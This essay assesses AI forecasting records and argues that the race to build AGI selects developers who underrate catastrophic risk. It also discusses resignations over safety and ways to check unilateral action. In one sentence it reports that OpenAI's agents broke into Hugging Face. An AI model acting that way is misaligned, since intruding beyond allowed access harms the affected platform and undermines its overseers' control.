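| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
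| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

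Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as within his ranges and two as misses, both much too slow. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Todd published in October, but several of the forecasts were for the end of December, which made low forecasts easier to identify than high ones. A score that only rises can exceed a forecast months early, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline. His own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies may still prove too optimistic. The misses are also not independent, because better models raise all these numbers together. Five low forecasts could therefore come from a single mistake about the speed of progress.

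Todd thinks he made such a mistake. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. He often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older one. That was reasonable when he couldn't tell which trend would hold, but it meant his forecasts would be too low if the faster one did.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and it later scored them on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters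 are therefore not poor forecasters in general, but they did worse on AI, where recent change was a better guide than the longer past.

### The problem AI was not expected to solve until 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered a survey by AI Impacts (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. One example of such a problem was any of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

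A forecast of even odds by 2054 still allows for a solution in 2026. If the researchers thought a solution was equally likely in any year until one came, their median date implies about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. A forecast of even odds within five years would have implied about 21%. The result is roughly five times as likely under the second forecast, which is strong evidence to get from one event, but not overwhelming.

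Survey answers to this question are also rough. For the previous year's survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 250 researchers about each of 39 tasks. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year of deciding to try. The answers put the famous problem 27 years away, the longest wait of any task. But answers in the survey depended heavily on wording. Half the participants named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by a given year. For AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers put even odds 17 years away and the second group's 34. Still, halving a wait of 27 or 30 years would leave it far longer than two years.

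AI Impacts had argued in its earlier essay that people who choose to work on AI may expect its milestones too soon. For this milestone, AI researchers' forecast was 28 years too late. Optimists outside the survey did little better. Todd had given a solution a 7% chance by December 2027, and at that rate the chance would have taken roughly twenty years to reach 50%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became one of the few to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One success doesn't show that Schmidt is a good forecaster, because someone who expects everything early will be right about whatever does come early.

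Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events about six years later and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace "just right".

### A group that expected human-level AI soon

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 took part. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed their answers. AI Digest had recruited the participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were unusually confident about AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

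| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
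| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Some participants answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, by the company's own measurement. Their forecasts for that benchmark tended to be slightly too high, while those made before the announcement were too low.

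The FrontierMath forecast is still impressive compared with the expert panel's. Todd's 32% was for a year later, and he gave it in August 2025, with several more months of evidence. Most of the panel expected less than he did. People who followed AI closely and thought human-level AI was near did much better on this question than a broader panel that included many distinguished experts.

Within the group, however, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others. They made higher benchmark forecasts but scored slightly worse on average, with a mean of −0.014 compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. One explanation is that the group did well because its members knew the field, and that the most hopeful members' extra optimism did not improve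 their accuracy.

Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, which is far better than people usually do on general-knowledge questions such as the length of the Nile. On revenue, they did so only 58% of the time. Only about a third of the participants gave usable ranges, and those may have been the more careful participants.

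The revenue forecasts are the more surprising failure because optimists had every reason to expect growth. Epoch AI found that many participants had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Although the survey had given them an outdated starting figure, tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

### Forecasts that came too early

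Optimists, by contrast, have been too early when they named a date for AI as capable as people. Elon Musk has given two such dates that have since passed. He told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in December 2024 he wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

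- Musk's forecast for 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025
- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021

The one prediction that came true was AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The 20% success rate is a poor estimate of optimists' accuracy because the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than what most optimists believe.

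A forecast can also miss by only a little. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that coding agents became far more useful and popular around the beginning of 2026. If that is what Altman had in mind, he predicted it a few months too early, whereas Hinton's forecast has been wrong for more than five years.

Within a single year, the same forecasters can seem to have predicted too much progress or too little. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. By July their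 preliminary figure was 75%. Yet revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at about $65 billion, and counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts even though it predicted faster progress overall than has occurred.

Over a longer period the believers' record is much worse. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In the same paper they predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, which was also decades too early. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that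 the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

The optimists knew as much about AI as anyone, and had chosen to work on it because they thought it could succeed. Yet between 1965 and 2000, someone with no technical knowledge could have rejected every forecast of human-level AI within twenty years and been right every time.

### Informed and biased at once

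A group can be too hopeful and still be more accurate than everyone else. Suppose a milestone is five years away. People outside the field expect it in 15 years. Careful people with an insider's knowledge would expect it in seven, but the most hopeful of them, who took jobs in the field, expect it in four. Selection has shortened the insiders' forecast by three years, yet it is off by only one year, while the outsiders' forecast is off by ten. Recent forecasts of AI progress look more like this example than like forecasts based on hope instead of knowledge.

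The same forecasters would do badly in a slower period. If the milestone were 15 years away, the outsiders would be right and the insiders would be 11 years too early. We can't tell from eighteen months of fast progress whether a forecaster who was right understood why AI would speed up or simply always expects fast progress.

Grading only the races that produced results also makes optimists look more accurate than they are. Suppose that in each of 20 races for different breakthroughs, optimists give success a 50% chance and sceptics give it 5%, and that two of the 20 succeed. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better.

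| | Optimists (50%) | Sceptics (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the two races that succeeded | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Average score in all 20 races | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Over all 20 races, the sceptics were better forecasters than the optimists, though someone who studied only the two successes would conclude that the optimists were much better. AI's forecasters attract attention now because AI is working, while few people go back to check the forecasts of scientists who expected cold fusion to supply the world's energy. A fair test of whether racers in general are too hopeful would need to include both groups.

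AI optimists may understand AI better than sceptics do, even if believers in difficult projects are usually wrong. The evidence that they do is now fairly good for short-term forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue. Many of their boldest beliefs are still untested. For example, 91% of the Anthropic staff surveyed by Sacher and colleagues expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

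### Why forecasts of AGI are still decades apart

Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas an AI researcher at a company may have to work with millions of lines of code and no clear score. If Erdil is right that benchmarks reveal little, every benchmark forecast could come true without AGI being much closer. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness, but companies can earn a great deal from AI that still needs people to direct it.

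In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecast dates for AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. Panel members first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a date for this, assuming it happens.

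Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that it would arrive before 2100, so the dates are later without that assumption. An expert who held exactly the median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050, and even odds only by the late 2050s.

The panel answered the survey between 20 April and 11 May, before the breakthroughs in mathematics. Its forecast of METR's time horizon was out of date almost immediately. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

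Some forecasters have since moved their predicted dates much earlier. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the *AI 2027* group's forecasters, gave even odds that what they call a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz also discusses the many people who remain sceptical.

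Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. They infer that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3, the same calculation would give a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 times.

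The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. An AI could replace the best AI researchers and still be worse than a good lawyer or too expensive to use as one. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace those researchers to lead quickly to AI that is good and cheap enough for work like a lawyer's, while the panel's median expert evidently expects some part of this to take much longer.

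Revisions to forecasts provide some evidence about bias even before AGI arrives. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way she will next change her mind, because if she could, she would already have changed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces how surveyed researchers' dates have shifted. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' surveys used a stricter definition and gave 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2023 date, given after the release of ChatGPT, was 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which suggests that researchers had been too cautious about AI of that kind.

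The panel has moved in the same direction. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, its members twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average rose most for superforecasters, whose earlier forecasts had been among the slowest. It rose by 0.39 points for them, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

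Sceptics can also avoid revising their views by changing what evidence would persuade them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed that AI solving Millennium Prize problems would be the time to panic. He complains that people now dismiss each such result and name another that would convince them. Believers do something similar when their date for AGI passes and they choose a later one. But a forecast of 2027 can be checked sooner than one of 2050. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have been too early, while the panel's median will still be untested.

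## Do those who think AGI is near also accept more danger?

People who expect AGI soon differ on whether it will be safe and on whether they are willing to build it despite the danger. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start AMI Labs, wrote in 2024 that human-level AI could be about a decade away. He thinks the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, as Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, but he still works there. Jacob Coxon had similar fears and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

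Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, co-founded a company that aims to automate work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) answers critics who say this will destroy the world.

### Who worries most?

AI experts who think AGI is near seem more worried about it than other AI experts. Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average answers to five of the statements.

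| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

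The safety researchers were the most likely to think that today's methods could produce AGI, and by far the least likely to think the risks are overstated. This makes sense, because someone who doubts that AI will ever be very capable has little reason to fear it.

People who want AGI soon are a different group from people who expect it soon. Respondents who thought we should build it soon rated the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought we should never build it. So those who want AGI soon mostly seem to see less danger, rather than accept a danger they see.

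The sample is small. Only 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. There may have been just seven of them, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. About one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and two thirds of those were academics, so the results may not hold for staff at frontier AI companies.

Field suggests that many sceptics haven't come across the arguments for AI risk. Only 21% of respondents knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the idea were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. It may also arise because worried people read more about the subject. Field also gave each respondent one of four passages to read,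 three of which were warnings about technology. Opinions hardly changed, which counts against ignorance as the main cause of scepticism.

### How much danger will a racer accept?

A race could still select people who accept more danger. To see how, let q be the chance that success leads to a disaster, and L the size of the loss as the racer counts it. The first section's rule for staying in a race then becomes

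p × h × (V − q × L) ≥ c.

With the same numbers as before (h = 0.3, V = 40 and c = 3) and a loss of 100, a candidate who thinks the goal has a 25% chance of being feasible will race only if there is no danger. A candidate at 50% accepts a danger of up to 20%, and one at 90% accepts up to 29%. All three dislike disaster equally, but the more confident candidates accept more danger because they expect more from racing.

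Among people who are equally sure that AGI is near, the rule selects those who think it safest. If two candidates both see a 50% chance that AGI is near, one who puts the danger at 10% enters, while one who puts it at 30% stays out. If people's estimates of the danger contain random errors, the racers as a group will therefore tend to underestimate it, just as they tend to overestimate their chances of success.

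L also depends on whose losses the racer counts. If other people's losses bring the total to 1,000, the candidate at 50% accepts a danger of only 2%. The experiments on entrepreneurs' attitudes to risk involved the participants' own money, so they don't settle whose losses founders count.

### When one actor is enough

Even if every developer took everyone's losses into account, harmful projects could go ahead too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects all the others. Each member wants only what is best for everyone and relies on their own judgement. The group then acts more often than it should, because the action goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it.

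Suppose five laboratories independently assess a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. With ten laboratories, it would be 89%.

The table compares this with two other ways of deciding. It assumes that each laboratory also has a 20% chance of misjudging a good project as harmful.

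| Rule | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory can act alone | 67% | Almost 100% |
| Three of the five must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone on their own judgement. According to an entry on the EA Forum, people can apply it by discussing an action before anyone takes it, adopting a procedure for deciding as a group, or making a habit of deferring to the other members.

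A laboratory that can't consult the others can still consider why they haven't acted. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less. In its example of five laboratories, if good and harmful projects are equally common, a laboratory that judges a project to be good should be 80% sure that it is. But its decision matters only if the other four have declined. If they declined because they judged the project harmful, the laboratory should be only 1.5% sure that the project is good.

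*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many reformers and inventors did things that most of their contemporaries would have stopped. But most of them could do only limited harm, and no historical record could include an invention that killed everyone.

AI companies fit the model only partly. They read much of the same research, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If the five laboratories always made the same mistakes, a harmful project would go ahead 20% of the time instead of 67%. But the profit motive makes a harmful project more likely, because a company that wins the race gains more than the public does and bears only part of the harm.

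### Did the people who understood the danger stay away?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) think selection shaped the AI companies from the start. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that some people in 2015 already expected it to be very hard to make a superintelligence safe, but that none of those people founded OpenAI. Those who publicly called the danger unacceptable met with puzzled looks. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who called AI dangerous but exciting could raise tens of millions of dollars. In their account, the people who started companies had heard the arguments and found a way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. They say they talked to many of these founders beforehand.

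This argument doesn't require the founders to be unusually reckless. Yudkowsky and Soares expect anyone who starts a bold company to overrate its chances, and think AI differs only because failure would be so much worse. It also doesn't require AI researchers in general to underrate the danger, because the people who go ahead will mostly be those who underrate it.

Several founders have nevertheless said that the danger is large.

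| Founder | When | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind | The chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Sam Altman | February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch | Superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
| Elon Musk | 2018, five years before he started xAI | AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons |
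| Dario Amodei | While leading Anthropic | The chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation might be 10% to 25% |

These statements rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which every founder thought AI was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the founders' estimates are still too low. They also guess that some founders don't fully believe what they say about the danger, and see the danger as an exciting story rather than something that could happen to their own families.

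That reply makes the argument hard to test. If a founder who calls the danger small has deceived himself, and one who calls it large doesn't mean it, no statement could count against the argument. Actions are better evidence, though also ambiguous. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that his former manager, Hubinger, means what he says about extinction. Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, starting long before language models made anyone rich. But he is an employee who joined to work on safety, so his sincerity doesn't tell us whether a founder is sincere.

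An article in Salon (2024) argues that people who feared AGI did the most to start the race. They popularised the idea of AGI in books and blog posts and organised conferences about it, and many later worked for the leading companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned about AI for years, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

Both accounts could be right about different people. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may want to be involved in building it. Someone who thinks the chance is 95% has nothing to gain from building it, and someone who thinks AI will never amount to much has no reason to try. The founders would then come from the middle, more worried than most people but less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares.

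The leaders of specialist AI companies also voice more fear than the heads of large technology firms. Benton notes that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of Google, Microsoft and Meta did not sign the 2023 statement saying this. The contrast is imperfect, because DeepMind belongs to Google, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the underlying risk was pretty high, though he expected people to rise to the challenge.

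How these leaders got their jobs could explain much of the difference. Almost everyone who starts an AGI company thinks that AI could become enormously powerful, which gives them more to fear. The head of an established firm may invest in AI mainly to protect the existing business. Leaders of specialist companies also have a commercial reason to mention danger, because it suggests that their products are powerful.

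### Why build something you fear?

Many people building AI say that someone else will develop it anyway. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been slow to work on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Ten years earlier, Altman had told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI.

A person will accept much more danger if she believes that a rival would otherwise build the same thing. The candidate who counts everyone's losses would normally accept only a 2% chance of disaster. But if she is 90% sure that a rival would otherwise build the same thing with the same danger, her own success adds only a tenth of that danger, so she will accept a project with a 20% chance of disaster. If every company reasons this way, each counts only a small part of the danger they create together, and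 each gives the others their reason to continue.

Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. That could be true even if their presence makes the race faster. Suppose rivals are certain to build AGI if no one else does first, and their system has a 20% chance of causing disaster. A careful company has an even chance of beating them with a system whose risk is 10%. Its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But if its entry also makes the rivals hurry, and the risk from their system rises to 32%, the overall risk rises to 21%.

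Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, writes that each American company claims only it will use the technology morally. He rejects this claim and the argument that the United States must develop the technology before China does. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people didn't give China as their reason when OpenAI began. Competition with China may still be a good reason, but if people adopted it later, it can't explain why they started.

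Some leaders think the benefits are worth the risk. Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and pointed out that this left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Even 10% is ten thousand times higher than that. The same standard may not suit both, because engineers can learn from thousands of earlier bridges, and AI might bring benefits that bridges can't, such as cures for diseases. But an AI catastrophe would kill billions of people who were never asked whether the benefits were worth the risk to them.

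A few people don't regard human extinction as an overriding objection to building AGI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), has asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him but treat this view as uncommon. They think most people in the industry would hate that outcome but have grown used to the risk of it.

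People can grow used to danger even in a field that doesn't select for those who accept it. For more than two decades, anaesthetists did not reduce a death rate of one to ten in every 10,000 operations, because it was already low compared with the other risks of surgery. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the death rate by a factor of about a hundred. If habit is the main problem at AI companies, better standards could help even with the same people in charge.

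### Who leaves over safety, and should others follow?

Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and neither was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. Coxon said his colleagues carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

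Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

David Robinson left OpenAI a month later, after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures and that the failures get bigger as systems become more capable, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports,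 with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Since neither man had stopped believing in AGI, their departures made their companies less worried on average rather than more hopeful about feasibility.

In a letter published on 8 October, Bengio asks more people to do the same. He admits that he once played down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved. He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release. Bengio has a stake in this, since he would like some of these employees to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than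 $200 million to its work.

Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic should depend on how his leaving would change the danger. His estimate alone doesn't show that he is wrong to stay, because it covers AI as a whole, and the danger would not disappear if he left. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped: if they and their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Someone whose replacement would be much less careful has a good reason to stay. That reason weakens if many people leave together, because the company can't easily replace them all.

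Some people who stay may not be making this calculation. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described "almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Benton instead left Anthropic's safety team in late August and is joining the independent evaluator METR, where he will still work on the problem but won't answer to a company in the race.

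### Do companies grow less cautious as doubters leave?

Yudkowsky described a possible downside of such departures in a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average speed of the rest. Yudkowsky argued that something similar happens to a group after a shock, such as a failed prophecy. The members with the most doubts leave first, so average commitment rises even if nobody changes their mind. The group also loses the people who argued for moderation, so those who remain may push one another to greater extremes.

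A few resignations can't change a large company's average opinion much. Suppose 5,000 employees put the danger at 10% on average, and ten people who put it at 50% resign. The average falls only to 9.9%. But if those ten came from a safety team of 50 with an average of 20%, the team's average falls to 12.5%. The departures could matter a lot if that team decides when a model is ready for release.

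No public data show whether this has happened at an AI company. Anthropic surveyed its staff in August 2026, just before Coxon resigned, so the survey can't show what changed afterwards. New employees would complicate any later comparison. Robinson was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, so opinion among its staff must depend heavily on whom it hires. If public resignations put off cautious applicants, hiring could lower concern among staff faster than the resignations do.

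Departures can also make the people who remain more outspoken. Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to Coxon, and Benton wrote about his own departure sooner than he had planned. Within days Amodei published a plan for developing AI more cautiously. Coxon wasn't the only cause, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer and concern was already high. Still, this is the opposite of what one would expect from Yudkowsky's essay, at least in the short run.

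Coxon's exit should also tell outsiders more than a lifelong critic's would, because he had joined Anthropic expecting it to be more cautious.

### What could offset the selection?

Legal liability would make developers count more of other people's losses, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion expects to pay only $10 billion, because a disaster would bankrupt it. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody could sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents to reflect the greater harm that the company risked, so that it pays before a disaster makes that impossible.

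Liability also does little to restrain a founder who wrongly believes his system is safe, because he doesn't expect to pay. Compulsory insurance might work better. The insurer would set the premium by its own estimate of the danger, and insurers aren't selected for optimism the way founders in the race are.

An outside body with a veto would add another independent judgement. In the example of the five laboratories, suppose any project that a laboratory wants to pursue needs approval from a reviewer who is also wrong 20% of the time. The chance that a harmful project goes ahead falls from 67% to 13%, while a good project still has an 80% chance of going ahead. This works only if the reviewer doesn't share the laboratories' mistakes and the laboratories can't keep applying until they get a yes.

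Such a reviewer would need to know what the companies are doing. Benton points out that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and he wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses. The AI publication Transformer, which carried Bengio's letter, argued in September 2026 that scrapping a model called Astra 6.1 looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to make it.

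The companies could instead decide together, as Bostrom and colleagues' principle suggests. But a vote would only correct errors made by a minority, so it wouldn't help if the companies that joined the race all underestimate the danger. They would also need legal protection. Benton warns that companies that agree to hold back could currently face antitrust liability. At the end of September 2026, the leaders of AI companies signed a nonbinding promise with President Trump to introduce more safety measures.

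Governments could make an agreement binding, though history isn't encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic weapons, and the plan collapsed within a year. Yoshua Bengio blames the collapse on a race that neither side would leave first. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

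In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met this condition, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the promise.

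Some forecasters might think the time has come for OpenAI to help a rival. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, although that isn't quite AGI. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a rival was about to win and was careful enough to deserve help. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, though its head of alignment science says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.
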